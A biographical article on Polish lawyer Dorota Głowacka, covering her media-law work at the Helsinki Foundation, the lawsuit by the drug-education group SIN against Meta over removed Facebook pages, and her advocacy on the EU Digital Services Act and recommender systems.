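# Dorota Głowacka, digital-rights lawyer at the Panoptykon Foundation

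## Legal training, the Helsinki Foundation and the move to Panoptykon

Dorota Głowacka is a Polish lawyer who works on freedom of speech and privacy online. She handles court cases and advocacy about large technology companies at the Panoptykon Foundation, a non-governmental organisation in Warsaw. She previously worked in media law, spending years helping journalists at the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights (HFHR), where the threat to speech usually came from lawsuits or the police. She has since worked on the wider question of who may remove lawful speech from the internet and who reviews those decisions. She has opposed Facebook in a lawsuit by a drug-education group that Panoptykon supports, and the Polish state in the dispute over how far officials should be able to order content removed.

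HFHR has worked from Warsaw since 1989. It monitors human-rights violations, runs training and gives legal aid, especially in cases that could settle a question of law for many people. Panoptykon has a narrower field. Since 2009 it has monitored the state agencies and corporations that collect data on a massive scale, according to CPDP's *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, a conference biography of Panoptykon's president. GISWatch's *Katarzyna Szymielewicz* confirms that it belongs to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations from across Europe. Much of what these groups now argue about concerns the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU regulation that sets duties for online intermediaries, with the heaviest for the largest platforms. For example, a platform that removes a user's post must give the user reasons and a way to complain.

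### Łódź and the Observatory of Media Freedom

Głowacka studied law at the University of Łódź and stayed on as a doctoral student in its department of international law and international relations. Her public biographies do not state whether she completed the doctorate. The Panoptykon Foundation's staff page, *Our team*, lists her as a law graduate "incl. doctoral studies". A dissertation in the university's repository, *Internetowe archiwa prasy*, deals with the legal management of online press archives, a subject she researched from 2015. Its English abstract shares some wording with a report she co-wrote in 2016. This suggests that she wrote the dissertation, but the abstract does not name an author.

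At HFHR she coordinated the Observatory of Media Freedom in Poland, a legal programme dating from 2008. According to *Media online archives* (Głowacka, Smętek and Warso, 2016), its lawyers took up strategic cases of journalists, bloggers and artists who had acted in the public interest, and gave free help to journalists who could not afford a lawyer. They also monitored trials and wrote amicus curiae briefs (opinions submitted by an outsider to a case to assist the judges) for Polish courts and the European Court of Human Rights.

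She also held two outside posts during this time, both also listed in an undated festival biography, Festivals LAMPA's *Dorota Głowacka*. She was a national expert in FRANET, the research network through which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights gathers information on law and practice in each member state. For the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, she coordinated the working group on data protection and privacy rights in "HELP in the 28", a training project for legal professionals in what were then the EU's 28 states. She also attended the Oxford Internet Institute's summer programme for doctoral students. Privacy was part of her work well before she joined Panoptykon, which is devoted to it, and this matters for how she argued about speech.

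Her early texts for the foundation are about media law. Its quarterly published her article on the rules for journalists' use of court files (Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, 2013) and one she wrote with Adam Ploszka on the media in election periods and the case law of Polish and international courts (Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, 2014).

### Old articles and the right to be forgotten

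The fullest piece of research under her name from these years concerns newspaper articles that people want taken off the internet. Her Polish summary of the project (Głowacka, 2017) began with a weekly that had asked HFHR for help. In 2003 the weekly had published an article about a local quarrel over a contract to serve a social-welfare centre. In autumn 2014 a firm that sold online marketing and reputation protection wrote to the editors on behalf of a company in the quarrel. The firm argued that the article put its client in a bad light and was out of date because the parties had since settled. It threatened to seek at least 100,000 złoty and criminal penalties, and it sent the letter three times in quick succession. The editors refused because they stood by the article's accuracy and regarded the letters as an attempt to force them to censor the past.

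To find out whether this was an isolated case, Głowacka coordinated a study with two HFHR colleagues, Joanna Smętek and Zuzanna Warso. They surveyed 23 Polish newsrooms, 11 national and 12 local, and analysed law, journalistic codes and court rulings in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. In the previous five years, every newsroom had received demands to block archived material. Most local titles had received ten or fewer, while two national ones had received more than fifty.

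Thirteen of the 23 newsrooms thought that blocking an archived article was never justified, yet only four had never done it. Two local papers had always complied when asked. Only nine newsrooms had guidelines or a settled custom for handling such demands; two had them in writing, and one had made them public. Half of the local papers decided without a lawyer. Twenty-three newsrooms are too few to estimate rates for the Polish press, and the survey covered only publishers, not the people who wanted articles removed. Still, the survey makes a plausible case that a threatening letter could get an article blocked whether or not the law supported the demand.

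The courts protected archives more than the editors' conduct suggests. The researchers found 19 domestic rulings, 15 Polish and four Hungarian, all in civil suits over personal rights such as reputation and privacy. In most of them, the judges refused to have an article blocked even where it had wronged the claimant, and thought it enough to add a note with an apology, a correction or an update. They accepted that an online article can damage privacy more than a printed one because many more people can find it, but they considered a complete archive worth protecting in its own right.

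Głowacka criticised one judgment that went the other way. Journalists had written about irregularities in the use of social assistance in a rural district. They presented one woman as a victim of the abuses and published her full name without having contacted her, so her neighbours could read that she lived on welfare. In October 2014 the Court of Appeal in Kraków ordered the whole article blocked. Głowacka agreed that an apology beneath the text would not have helped the woman, since the disclosure would have remained. But in her view the article was otherwise sound and its subject mattered to the public, so the court should have ordered the paper to delete only the woman's name and any other identifying details. She added that, under Supreme Court case law, judges must check whether the remedy a claimant requests is the right one, even when the defendant does not raise the point. This duty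 matters here because claimants in these cases mostly asked for the most drastic remedy.

From the rulings the study drew five things to weigh when a demand comes in:

- The purpose of the publication. A wanted notice has done its job once the police make the arrest, while most journalism is meant to last.
- The nature and form of the information. An insult, a false allegation and a true but intimate fact call for different answers, and a photograph may call for a different one from a text.
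- Whether circumstances have changed. The mere passing of time does not count.
- Whether the newsroom has met its own duties, such as showing the date of publication clearly.
- Whether the person complaining is a public figure or a private one.

Głowacka and her colleagues recommended that archives stay complete, that editors prefer adding to an article over cutting it, and that blocking be exceptional and limited to what is necessary. They recommended against a general duty for publishers to keep checking old articles for accuracy. The person harmed by an outdated story must therefore spot it, and may learn of it only when an employer does. Under the recommendations, editors should still correct errors openly once they know of them.

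In the 2014 *Google Spain* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person can, under certain conditions, ask a search engine to remove a link from its results. An article could then stay on a newspaper's site but be very hard to find, and the search company made the first decision about whether to remove the link.

### The Ombudsman's debate on Facebook

Głowacka raised that last point again in a different dispute on 18 November 2016, when the Polish Ombudsman, Adam Bodnar, held a public debate on Facebook, hate speech and free expression. Facebook had recently taken down pages linked to the Independence March, an annual nationalist demonstration in Warsaw, and to the far-right National Radical Camp. Nationalist politicians and activists came to complain, and anti-discrimination groups came to answer them. Facebook's head of public policy wrote that the company did not think it appropriate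 to take part in a debate confined to one service. Biuro Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich's *Stenogram debaty „Facebook* (2016) is the Ombudsman's full transcript of the debate. Bodnar, formerly of HFHR, called on Głowacka as one of two experts from the foundation.

She began by saying that the problem was older than the case of the nationalists' pages and affected content from across the political spectrum. Facebook had blocked pictures of women breastfeeding and, in Australia, a photograph of a plus-size model on the ground that it promoted an unhealthy lifestyle. A user in France was suing over the removal of a picture of Gustave Courbet's painting *The Origin of the World*, the only such lawsuit she knew of at the time.

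Her legal argument started from *Google Spain*. She conceded that the ruling was about a different issue but thought its underlying idea also applied here. Internet companies are private, but they have so much influence over the flow of information that they affect whether people can use their basic rights. They should therefore take those rights into account, and the public can demand that the state ensure this through some form of control and an effective way to seek redress.

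The concrete proposal was a "counter-notice" procedure. Under the "notice and take down" system in Polish law on electronic services, which put an EU directive into effect, a host escaped liability if it removed content that someone had reported as illegal. Głowacka pointed out that this encourages hosts to remove whatever anyone reports. A counter-notice procedure would require the host to tell the author about the complaint and let the author contest the decision, so the host would hear both sides and have more information. She called this only a first step, because a "private arbiter" would still be deciding, and rather arbitrarily, so some state oversight would also be needed. She also wondered whether softer instruments could help, such as EU guidance on human rights for technology firms.

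Marcin Olender of Google agreed with Głowacka about the incentive, saying that the law at that time very strongly rewarded companies for taking material down after a complaint rather than leaving it up. He said a right of objection might rebalance the system. He added that YouTube, which Google owns, received complaints more often about what it left online than about what it removed.

Other speakers raised objections. Joanna Grabarczyk of HejtStop, a campaign against hate speech, said that even a review within 48 hours was an eternity for someone under attack online. Głowacka had left open whether the author should get a hearing before or after the removal. A hearing beforehand protects the author but prolongs the harm to the victim. Paweł Knut, of the Campaign Against Homophobia, pointed out that Facebook's hate-speech rules protected gay and transgender people more than Polish criminal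 law did, so holding the company to national law alone would have left them worse off. Głowacka's proposals dealt with procedure and review and largely left aside which speech to forbid, and she had not asked for Facebook to be held to national law alone. She could therefore defend people's right to a fair process without having to like their pages. The DSA later took much the same approach by requiring reasons and a complaint procedure.

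### Reporters, police and protest

Głowacka (2018) returned to the subject of state power in *Relacjonowanie demonstracji przez media*, which sets out international standards for journalists who cover demonstrations. HFHR had seen a dangerous rise in incidents over the previous two years. Someone had assaulted a Polsat News cameraman filming a protest against logging in the Białowieża Forest, police officers had posed as press photographers at a football match, and the broadcasting regulator had threatened to fine the television company TVN over its coverage of protests around parliament, before backing down.

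Her argument rested on the Strasbourg court's view that gathering information is protected as part of press freedom. Police must therefore distinguish reporters from protesters, and must not detain them, remove them or seize their equipment without good reason. The right to film applies even when an assembly is illegal or violent, and the public has more reason to see it if it turns violent. The state must also protect reporters from other people in the crowd, but may not use their safety as an excuse to keep them away. Głowacka extended the protection beyond the established press to citizen journalists and human-rights defenders who are there to inform the public. In return, they must stay neutral and, where possible, make themselves identifiable to the police. Since Poland had no specific provisions for journalists at demonstrations, she looked to the courts to develop the guarantees.

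### The post at Panoptykon

That analysis places her at HFHR in 2018. Her public biographies do not give the year she joined Panoptykon. The two foundations were also linked through Barbara Grabowska-Moroz, a former HFHR lawyer who filed an application in Strasbourg with Panoptykon activists over the lack of protection against illegal surveillance in Polish law, according to about:intel's *My Profile*.

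Głowacka is an Advocacy and Litigation Expert at the Panoptykon Foundation. The foundation describes her field as precedent-setting court cases and advocacy on the regulation of big technology companies, with an interest in free speech and online privacy. Her job combines litigation and advocacy, which many organisations keep separate. A lawsuit can show in detail what a platform did to one user, which helps legislators decide what platforms should owe to everyone.

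Głowacka and Katarzyna Szymielewicz, the foundation's co-founder and president, both work on technology companies. Szymielewicz sets the foundation's strategy and coordinates its advocacy on technology regulation in Poland and the EU. She was a lawyer at the international firm Clifford Chance from 2005 to 2009, according to Privacy Conference 2018's *Katarzyna Szymielewicz* (2018), and was vice-president of EDRi from 2012 to 2020. Another colleague, Karolina Iwańska, held a role similar to Głowacka's before leaving for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, where she works on platforms and artificial intelligence.

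State surveillance is mainly Wojciech Klicki's field. He follows legislation in Poland, writes legal analyses and leads court cases aimed at bringing the secret services under supervision. Biennale Warszawa's *Wojciech Klicki* lists the police and the secret services as his main interest. Głowacka's work concerns the state when it regulates platforms or seeks a say in what they take down.

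## The lawsuit over Facebook's removal of a drug-education group's pages

Since at least 2021, Głowacka has written and spoken for Panoptykon about a lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The claimant is Społeczna Inicjatywa Narkopolityki (SIN, the Civil Society Drug Policy Initiative), a Polish association founded in 2011. Its members work in clubs, at music festivals and online to discourage drug use and reduce the risks for people who take drugs anyway, an approach known as harm reduction.

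### The removals and the claim

SIN used Facebook to reach young people, find volunteers and raise money. In 2018 the company removed one of SIN's groups and then its page, which had 16,000 followers and seven years of posts. The only explanation it gave was that they were "in violation of Community Standards", its rules on content. In January 2019 it removed one of SIN's Instagram accounts on similar grounds. SIN appealed through Facebook's appeal mechanism without success. According to the Panoptykon Foundation's page on the case, SIN's members still do not know which posts caused the removals.

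On 7 May 2019 SIN sued in the Warsaw Regional Court (case IV C 608/19), asking for its pages and accounts back and a public apology. Panoptykon supports the case as strategic litigation, meaning it hopes for a ruling that will help many people besides SIN. It picked SIN because the group works in the public interest and depended heavily on Facebook.

Łukasz Lasek, Bartosz Troczyński and Piotr Golędzinowski of the law firm Wardyński & Partners took on the case pro bono at Panoptykon's request. According to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Facebook’s private censorship*, the fund, which finances digital-rights lawsuits in Europe, granted Panoptykon €65,650 for the case. Głowacka's documented work on the case was for Panoptykon. She co-wrote accounts of it in 2021, 2023 and 2024, commented publicly on the judgment, and discussed in a Panoptykon podcast whether this suit and one by the right-wing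 party Konfederacja would change Facebook's practice.

Panoptykon calls what happened to SIN "private censorship", by which it means that a platform removes lawful content or accounts without giving reasons or a working appeal. Its other examples include Facebook's removal of Chris Niedenthal's photographs of the 2017 Independence March, apparently because they showed nationalist symbols. The foundation accepts that platforms should remove hate speech and incitement to violence, but it objects to unexplained removals that nobody outside the company can review.

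In late 2018 the Polish government announced an agreement with Facebook that gave Polish users a "point of contact" for contesting removals. Panoptykon considered it inadequate because Facebook still made the decision, by unclear criteria and without outside control. The point of contact closed in August 2023.

### Why a removal could infringe personal rights

A private company has no general duty to publish anyone, so SIN needed a legal basis for its claim against Facebook. It relied on Articles 23 and 24 of the Polish Civil Code, which protect "personal rights". SIN used these rights to get content restored, whereas claimants in the newspaper-archive cases Głowacka had studied at HFHR used them to get articles blocked.

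Organisations have personal rights too. In 1986 the Polish Supreme Court described them as the non-financial assets that allow an organisation to do the work set out in its statutes. SIN said that Facebook had infringed two of them:

- Freedom of speech, because SIN could no longer publish to its audience or communicate with it through the removed pages.
- Reputation, because the removal suggested that SIN's work was harmful and so made the group look less trustworthy.

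Under Article 24, a claimant has a claim only if the infringement was unlawful. The claimant can then demand that the other side undo its effects, for example by making a public statement. This is why SIN asked for an apology as well as the return of its pages.

The harder part of SIN's argument was showing that the removals were unlawful, because users accept Facebook's terms when they open an account. SIN argued that powerful companies, like states, must respect free speech, fair process and the right to an effective remedy. It said that terms allowing arbitrary removal are therefore void, and that users' consent to them does not count when there is no real alternative. About 80% of Polish internet users were on Facebook when SIN sued, which supports the claim that they lacked an alternative. Still, these principles developed mainly as limits on governments, and a court could reasonably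 hesitate to apply them in full to a company. Głowacka had made a similar argument at the Ombudsman's debate in 2016.

In January 2023 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-rights organisation, sent the Warsaw court a brief on German court rulings. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held that platforms must give users reasons and an effective appeal and, in principle, must hear the user before removing a whole account. Meta asked the Warsaw court to reject the brief. German judgments do not bind Polish courts, but they made SIN's demands look less unusual.

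### The interim order and the translation bill

On 11 June 2019, after hearing only SIN's side, the court prohibited Facebook from removing SIN's current pages, profiles and groups, or blocking individual posts, until the case ended. It also ordered Facebook to keep the deleted material, including comments and lists of followers, so that the company could restore everything if SIN won.

The court refused to have the old pages restored during the lawsuit, because this would have given SIN most of what it was suing for (Panoptykon Foundation, 2019). *Lawsuit Against Facebook for Violation of Personality Rights* (2022), an article from the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL), states that the order did require restoration. Panoptykon's report is better evidence, since it gives the court's reason for refusing, and the foundation had an incentive to report a bigger win. The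 order mattered to SIN right away, because that same month Instagram had blocked its posts warning against certain substances in hot weather and had threatened to remove its whole profile.

The main case then stalled over language. EU rules let a company refuse court papers in a language it does not understand, and Facebook sent SIN's claim back because nobody on Facebook Ireland's litigation team spoke Polish. SIN replied that Facebook had about 16 million Polish users and had a contract in Polish with each of them. The court still had the 28-page claim translated into English and charged SIN 8,841.56 złoty, about €2,000.

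Facebook filed its response to the claim in September 2020, sixteen months after SIN had sued. In November 2020, Panoptykon raised the money for the charge from donors in less than five days. SIN also appealed against the charge and lost in March 2022, though Meta must repay it if it finally loses the case. SIN already had free lawyers, but a small association without donors could have found the charge a good reason to give up, while for a multinational the amount is trivial.

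Facebook's appeal against the interim order failed on 14 May 2021. Głowacka wrote about this with two Panoptykon colleagues, Maria Wróblewska and Anna Obem, in EDRi's *Who will not be blocked by Facebook?* (2021). The article presented the lawsuit as a way to influence the DSA, which the European Parliament was then discussing. It also criticised a Polish government plan for a "Freedom of Speech Council" to hear users' complaints about removals, arguing that the council would not be independent and that political control should not replace the platforms' power.

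### Poland or Ireland

Throughout the case, Meta has argued that SIN should have sued in Ireland, where Meta's European company is based. Under Article 25 of the Brussels I bis Regulation, the EU law on which country's courts hear a civil dispute, the parties to a contract can choose the court in advance. Meta's terms name the Irish courts, and Meta argued that this clause also covers claims about personal rights.

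The Warsaw court rejected the argument in its 2024 judgment for three reasons, which Panoptykon set out in EDRi's *Six years in court fighting against arbitrary censorship* (2025):

- **Which terms applied.** Facebook introduced the Irish clause after it had removed SIN's pages. The terms in force in March 2018 sent disputes to courts in the United States.
- **Where the harm occurred.** EU law allows a claimant to bring a personal-rights case in the place of the infringement, which was Poland.
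- **Fairness.** Meta can hire lawyers anywhere, while a user or a small organisation would struggle with a foreign language and an unfamiliar legal system. The court therefore considered the clause unfair.

The reasoning on harm dates from the interim order. Article 7(2) of the regulation lets a claimant sue where the harmful event occurred. In the *eDate* case, the EU's Court of Justice had held that a person harmed by online content can sue where they have their centre of interests. The Warsaw judges acknowledged that SIN's complaint was the reverse, since Facebook had taken content down. They applied the rule anyway because SIN worked in Poland and wrote mainly in Polish for people living there, so it lost its audience and its good name there. They applied Polish law for similar reasons. In 2021 the appellate judges added that online debate about Polish public affairs takes place in Poland,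 even if it is virtual.

The court's reason based on the old terms helps only users whom Facebook blocked before it changed those terms. A valid choice-of-court clause normally overrides the rule about the place of harm, so anyone blocked later would also have to rely on the court's view that the clause is unfair. Consumers can generally sue at home under the same regulation, whatever the terms say, so the finding on fairness matters most to associations and businesses.

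### The judgment of March 2024

The first hearing took place on 7 February 2023, almost four years after SIN sued. The judge asked how the blocking had happened, what SIN had done to appeal and what came of it. Głowacka and Obem, who runs the foundation, described the hearing in EDRi's *Case challenging Meta’s arbitrary removal of Polish NGO’s accounts finally in court* (2023). Meta's representatives tried to show that teaching people to reduce the harm from drugs amounts to promoting drugs. Głowacka and Obem thought this was mistaken but also irrelevant to the case, because SIN was complaining about the arbitrary and opaque way Meta had banned it.

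The court heard more witnesses in June 2023 and February 2024 and gave judgment on 13 March 2024. It ordered Meta to restore the removed content and apologise publicly. According to Wardyński & Partners' *Civil Society Drug Policy Initiative (SIN) v Meta*, the court found in its oral reasons that removing the content without explanation or a real appeal had violated SIN's freedom of expression, reputation and "sense of certainty and safety".

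In an article about the judgment that she wrote with Obem (Panoptykon Foundation, 2024), Głowacka said the court had clearly held that Facebook acts unlawfully if it blocks users without justification and without an effective way to challenge the decision. She described earlier attempts to appeal as "rather Kafkaesque" and hoped that "we will no longer be helpless against private censorship". She also valued the ruling for confirming that people can sue global platforms in Poland under Polish law, and said that Meta should have changed its practices without waiting for a court.

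Her account of what the court decided matches that of SIN's lawyers. The hope is harder to share, because the judgment was not final and a Polish regional court's ruling does not bind other courts, though other claimants can cite it. The judgment came four years and ten months after the claim. By then SIN had almost regained its old number of followers through its own work, but it still lacked the archive of advice on the old page. Few people who lose an account have free lawyers, a foundation's support and a grant, as SIN did. Panoptykon conceded in 2025 that the case had shown how expensive and slow it is to go to court, and the Polish government has since proposed a faster official procedure for restoring content.

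The ruling is also narrower than Panoptykon's aims. The foundation wants platforms to allow anything that human-rights standards on free expression allow, with courts deciding disputed cases. According to the lawyers, the judgment rests on Facebook's failure to give reasons and offer an appeal. A platform that explained its decision properly and heard the user's objections could still argue that advice on safer drug use breaks its rules.

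### The appeal

Meta appealed on jurisdiction and the merits after the court delivered its written reasons in July 2024. In September 2024 the Warsaw Court of Appeal had not yet set a hearing date. In May 2025 the appeal was still pending and the old pages were still offline. No report of a ruling has appeared since.

Such a wait is not unusual. In 2026, a claimant in an unrelated case complained to the Polish Supreme Court about an appeal that had reached the Warsaw Court of Appeal in September 2024. In February 2026, the court had still not checked whether the appeal met the formal requirements. In another case, the Supreme Court dismissed a complaint about delay from parties who had gone 29 months without a hearing date.

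The businessman Rafał Brzoska and Omenaa Mensah sued Meta in a separate personal-rights dispute over scam advertisements that used their likenesses. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal kept a temporary ban on the advertisements showing Mensah but lifted the part about Brzoska as too broad, according to XYZ.pl's *A Warsaw judgment with global implications for Meta’s advertising model*. (A fund that the two own has invested in XYZ.pl.) The judges wanted orders against Meta to concern specific infringements. SIN should meet that requirement more easily because it wants particular deleted pages restored, but the decision does not settle whether its case belongs in Polish courts.

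### What the DSA would require today

The DSA now contains much of what SIN asked the court for. The EU adopted it in October 2022, and it began to bind the largest platforms in August 2023, which Panoptykon's 2024 article mistakenly gives as the adoption date. If Facebook removed SIN's page today, three articles of the DSA would apply in turn.

Article 17 would require Facebook to send SIN a clear and specific statement of reasons no later than the removal. The phrase "In violation of Community Standards" would fall well short, because the statement must include the facts behind the decision, which rule the content broke and why, whether the company used automated tools, and how to contest the decision.

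Under Article 20, SIN would then have at least six months to complain to Facebook free of charge. The company must handle complaints carefully and not arbitrarily, may not leave the decision to software alone, and must reverse a removal if the complaint shows it was unjustified.

Article 21 of the DSA would let SIN take the dispute to a certified independent body. Facebook would have to cooperate in good faith, but the body could not impose a binding solution. SIN could still go to court at any stage.

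Panoptykon said in May 2025 that Meta still gave users only generic reasons and few effective ways to appeal. Panoptykon was relying on complaints from people who had asked for its help, which do not show how often the problem occurs. In February 2026 Poland's consumer authority, UOKiK, brought charges against Meta because the company may be failing to give consumers effective ways to contact it, according to UOKiK's *No such number* (2026).

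Poland had not certified any dispute bodies by spring 2025, but Polish users can turn to bodies certified in other EU states. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, takes complaints in Polish about Facebook and Instagram free of charge. In the year to March 2026, it made more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average, according to its *Raport dotyczący przejrzystości* (2026). Where it could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases, and in 65 out of 100 for removals under rules on restricted goods and services, the kind of rule that Meta applies to drugs. These figures cover only decisions that users thought worth disputing, so the error rate across all removals is probably lower.

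In 72% of its decisions, however, the centre found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. The problem was worst for suspended accounts, where platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. A group in SIN's position might therefore get a favourable decision in about two months without anyone outside Meta seeing its posts. Meta would not have to follow that decision, and the centre is not always told whether platforms do. Meta will have to comply with the 2024 judgment if the Court of Appeal upholds it.

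## Advocacy on EU rules for platforms, algorithms and AI

While SIN's lawsuit over pages that Facebook removed was under way, Głowacka also worked on EU rules for recommender systems, the algorithms that select and order what each user sees. A post that these systems rank low can stay online but reach almost nobody. In December 2022, shortly after the DSA entered into force, she explained her views in an interview for NASK, Poland's state research institute for computer networks. The interview, Szczęsna's *Dezinformacja w świetle DSA*, dealt mainly with disinformation.

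### A business built on attention

Głowacka traced the problem to how the largest platforms earn money. Their services seem free, but the companies constantly observe and analyse what people do on them. They use the results to choose advertisements and other content that will hold each person's attention for as long as possible and influence their decisions, including political ones. In her view, the companies had gained enormous influence without matching responsibility. The EU's existing rules dated from the early 2000s, before Facebook, YouTube or the iPhone.

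The EU first relied on voluntary codes, which large internet companies signed on hate speech in 2016 and on disinformation in 2018. Meanwhile, researchers and whistleblowers, including former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, produced more and more evidence that the platforms' methods could spread hatred and falsehoods and harm people's mental health. Głowacka told NASK that after years of negotiating "soft" arrangements, the EU institutions decided on binding law.

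She had reviewed some of this evidence in July 2022, in a study of what the new rules would mean for the media (Głowacka, 2022). *Koniec dyktatu wielkich platform?* cites a comparison of reactions to different websites on Facebook between August 2020 and January 2021. Sites known for disinformation drew six times as many likes, shares and other interactions as reliable sources such as CNN. Some publishers' organisations also estimated that visits to their sites had fallen by between almost 30% and 50% after Facebook began to favour posts from friends and family in 2018. Meta denied that its changes had reduced the reach of reliable journalism.

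The sixfold difference could come from the algorithm or from people sharing false stories more eagerly. To separate the two causes, researchers need to know what the platform showed to whom and why, and the company holds that information. Panoptykon ran into this problem in its 2021 study of Facebook advertising, which Głowacka wrote up in Polish with Anna Obem. A user in the study asked Facebook which personal data it had used to show her particular advertisements and to infer that she was interested in health. Obem and Iwańska reported that the user received no meaningful answer.

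### What the campaigners wanted and what they got

Panoptykon tried to influence the DSA through EDRi and People vs BigTech, a coalition of groups that campaign on large technology companies. Głowacka took part as a Panoptykon employee and does not appear to have held office in EDRi. The groups commented on the planned reform before the European Commission published its draft. They then pressed the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments negotiate, for stronger amendments, including on the algorithms that personalise content. In the Council, Panoptykon dealt mainly with the Polish government.

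Negotiators agreed the final text in April 2022 after a 16-hour session. A few days later, Głowacka said that as recently as the previous week Panoptykon had been urging members of the Polish government and Poland's representatives in Brussels not to give in to the companies. Her comments appear in the foundation's press release *Trzy najważniejsze rzeczy, które zmieni DSA* (2022), which describes regulating algorithms as Panoptykon's priority from the beginning.

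Its boldest proposal was to make the largest platforms accept recommender systems from outside suppliers. A Facebook user could then have chosen a feed that ranked news by reliability, perhaps one run by a group of newspapers. EU lawmakers rejected the idea. Głowacka thought they might have done so because some practical questions had no clear answers, or because the technology industry was bound to resist.

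The largest platforms must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning the analysis of personal data to predict what someone will like. In April 2022, Głowacka welcomed this as an alternative to feeds designed to maximise screen time. By July she was more sceptical. She thought a purely chronological feed could be "indigestible" for people who reasonably want some selection, and she expected most users to keep the default anyway.

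The final Article 27 also requires online platforms, not only the largest ones, to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Głowacka's study presented this as a duty of the largest services only. The Panoptykon Foundation (2023) pointed out in May that the official Polish translation of the article mistakenly contained the same restriction.

Many digital-rights groups wanted a complete ban on using personal data to target advertisements. Lawmakers banned platforms only from targeting advertisements through profiling that uses children's data or sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political views. Głowacka thought this probably left a gap, because a platform might be able to work out that someone is ill from the pages they visit, and she feared that regulators would find the ban hard to enforce.

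Głowacka told NASK that technology companies had spent almost €30 million on lobbying in the EU in 2021, while Panoptykon's yearly budget was below 1.5 million złoty, or a little over €300,000. Panoptykon did have allies: 50 groups signed an open letter to the European Parliament's consumer-protection committee in September 2021.

Głowacka had no doubt that the DSA would have protected people less without the groups' work. That is plausible but hard to verify, because many others were trying to influence the same text. She also said she was somewhat unsatisfied, because politicians had sometimes lacked the will to push through more radical changes that could "heal the internet".

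### Illegal and lawful disinformation

Głowacka stressed that the DSA is mainly about illegal content and that only some disinformation is illegal. Harmful conspiracy theories, for example, are often legal.

She expected the biggest improvement in how platforms handle illegal disinformation. People who report it can challenge a platform's refusal to act, and platforms must be more open about how they moderate content. Fact-checking organisations can apply to become "trusted flaggers", whose reports platforms must handle first. This may help less than it seems to, because the reports must concern illegal content and fact-checkers will often find that a post is false but lawful.

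Głowacka described herself as cautiously optimistic about the DSA's effect on lawful disinformation. She hoped it would force platforms to correct their systems, including their algorithm settings, if these turned out to promote false content. But she said much would depend on untested enforcement methods and on whether the companies took their new duties seriously or only pretended to.

This approach is also consistent with her objections to private censorship. A rule requiring platforms to delete false but lawful posts would have given them another reason to remove too much. By changing their ranking, platforms can leave the posts online but show them to fewer people. Głowacka recognised that this is also risky, because Facebook's decision to label an article as unreliable and limit its reach can be as arbitrary and opaque as a removal. The DSA therefore lets users contest reduced visibility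 as well as removals.

### From evidence to a changed algorithm

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections, public debate and public health. Under Article 35 they must reduce the risks they find, if necessary by changing their recommender systems. Article 40 lets approved researchers, including some who work with civil-society organisations, request internal data on these risks.

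Suppose that a video platform ranks videos partly by how many comments it expects them to attract. Researchers notice that videos promoting a fake cancer cure reach far more people than doctors' corrections do. If the videos are lawful, the DSA does not require the platform to delete them, but the evidence could still lead to a change:

1. The researchers use Article 40 to request the results of the platform's own tests, in which it gave expected comments less weight for a random group of users.
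2. They find that this group saw far fewer of the fake-cure videos than other users did. Since the platform chose the group at random, the ranking must have been part of the cause.
3. The platform has to deal with this finding in its risk assessment, because it concerns both public health and the design of a recommender system.
4. To reduce the risk, the platform gives comments less weight when it ranks health videos, and then measures the effect.
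5. If the platform does too little, the European Commission can investigate it and impose a fine of up to 6% of its annual turnover.

Codes of conduct can support the fourth and fifth steps. Głowacka explained that the DSA would give the voluntary code on disinformation a stronger status. Regulators would then consider whether a company follows the code when they judge if it has done enough about its risks, which would make the company's promises easier to enforce.

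The fourth step is the weak point because Article 35 leaves the platform some choice of measures. The platform could add warning labels to the videos and argue that this was enough. Changing the ranking is at least technically possible at short notice. *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (Szymielewicz, 2026) reports that Facebook introduced dozens of temporary measures before the 2020 US election, and that some pushed down posts likely to contain hate speech or false claims of voter fraud. Facebook made those decisions alone, and outsiders still know little about what the changes achieved.

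### Enforcement since 2023

The first companies had to submit their risk assessments in August 2023. Głowacka and Szymielewicz, who was then also advising the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, drafted *Fixing Recommender Systems*, a People vs Big Tech guide to what the Commission should look for. It lists six ways in which recommender systems may cause harm. For example, a platform may promote content that comes close to breaking its rules because it attracts reactions, or give more reach to users who provoke the strongest responses. The guide treats all six as hypotheses and accepts that researchers still disagree about how much of the harm comes from design and how much from ordinary human behaviour. To help settle this, the drafters wanted platforms to disclose technical details such as the data that goes into a ranking model and the goal the company trains it to pursue.

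The assessments fell well short of that. Szymielewicz reported that civil-society groups found them full of recycled material, with much about moderating individual posts and little about design. In February 2026 she considered independent audits and researchers' access to data to be at an early stage. She wants tougher enforcement and is not neutral, but the Commission has also found problems with data access. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for not giving researchers proper access to public data.

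The closest real case to the cancer-cure example is the 2024 Romanian presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate aligned with Russia, became the frontrunner after an influential TikTok campaign that Romanian intelligence services linked to foreign interference. The Commission opened an investigation into how TikTok had managed the risks, including those from its recommender system. In February 2026 the investigation was still open, and outsiders did not know whether TikTok had changed its algorithm.

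That month the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok in a separate case about addictive design, saying the company should change its recommender system, among other things. This is close to the kind of correction Głowacka had hoped for, although the case is about compulsive use rather than false content, and a preliminary finding does not bind the company.

Her caution about lawful disinformation was justified. The DSA lets regulators question how an algorithm works, but more than two years after the first assessments, Szymielewicz cited no case of them making a platform change its ranking to limit false content. Poland's delay in applying the DSA explains little of this, because the Commission supervises these duties.

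Głowacka was also right about feeds without profiling. According to Szymielewicz, the largest platforms offer feeds that are chronological or based on popular topics, but few people choose them, and many who do switch back. The companies can then say that users prefer the standard feed, even though the only alternative users have had is a poor one.

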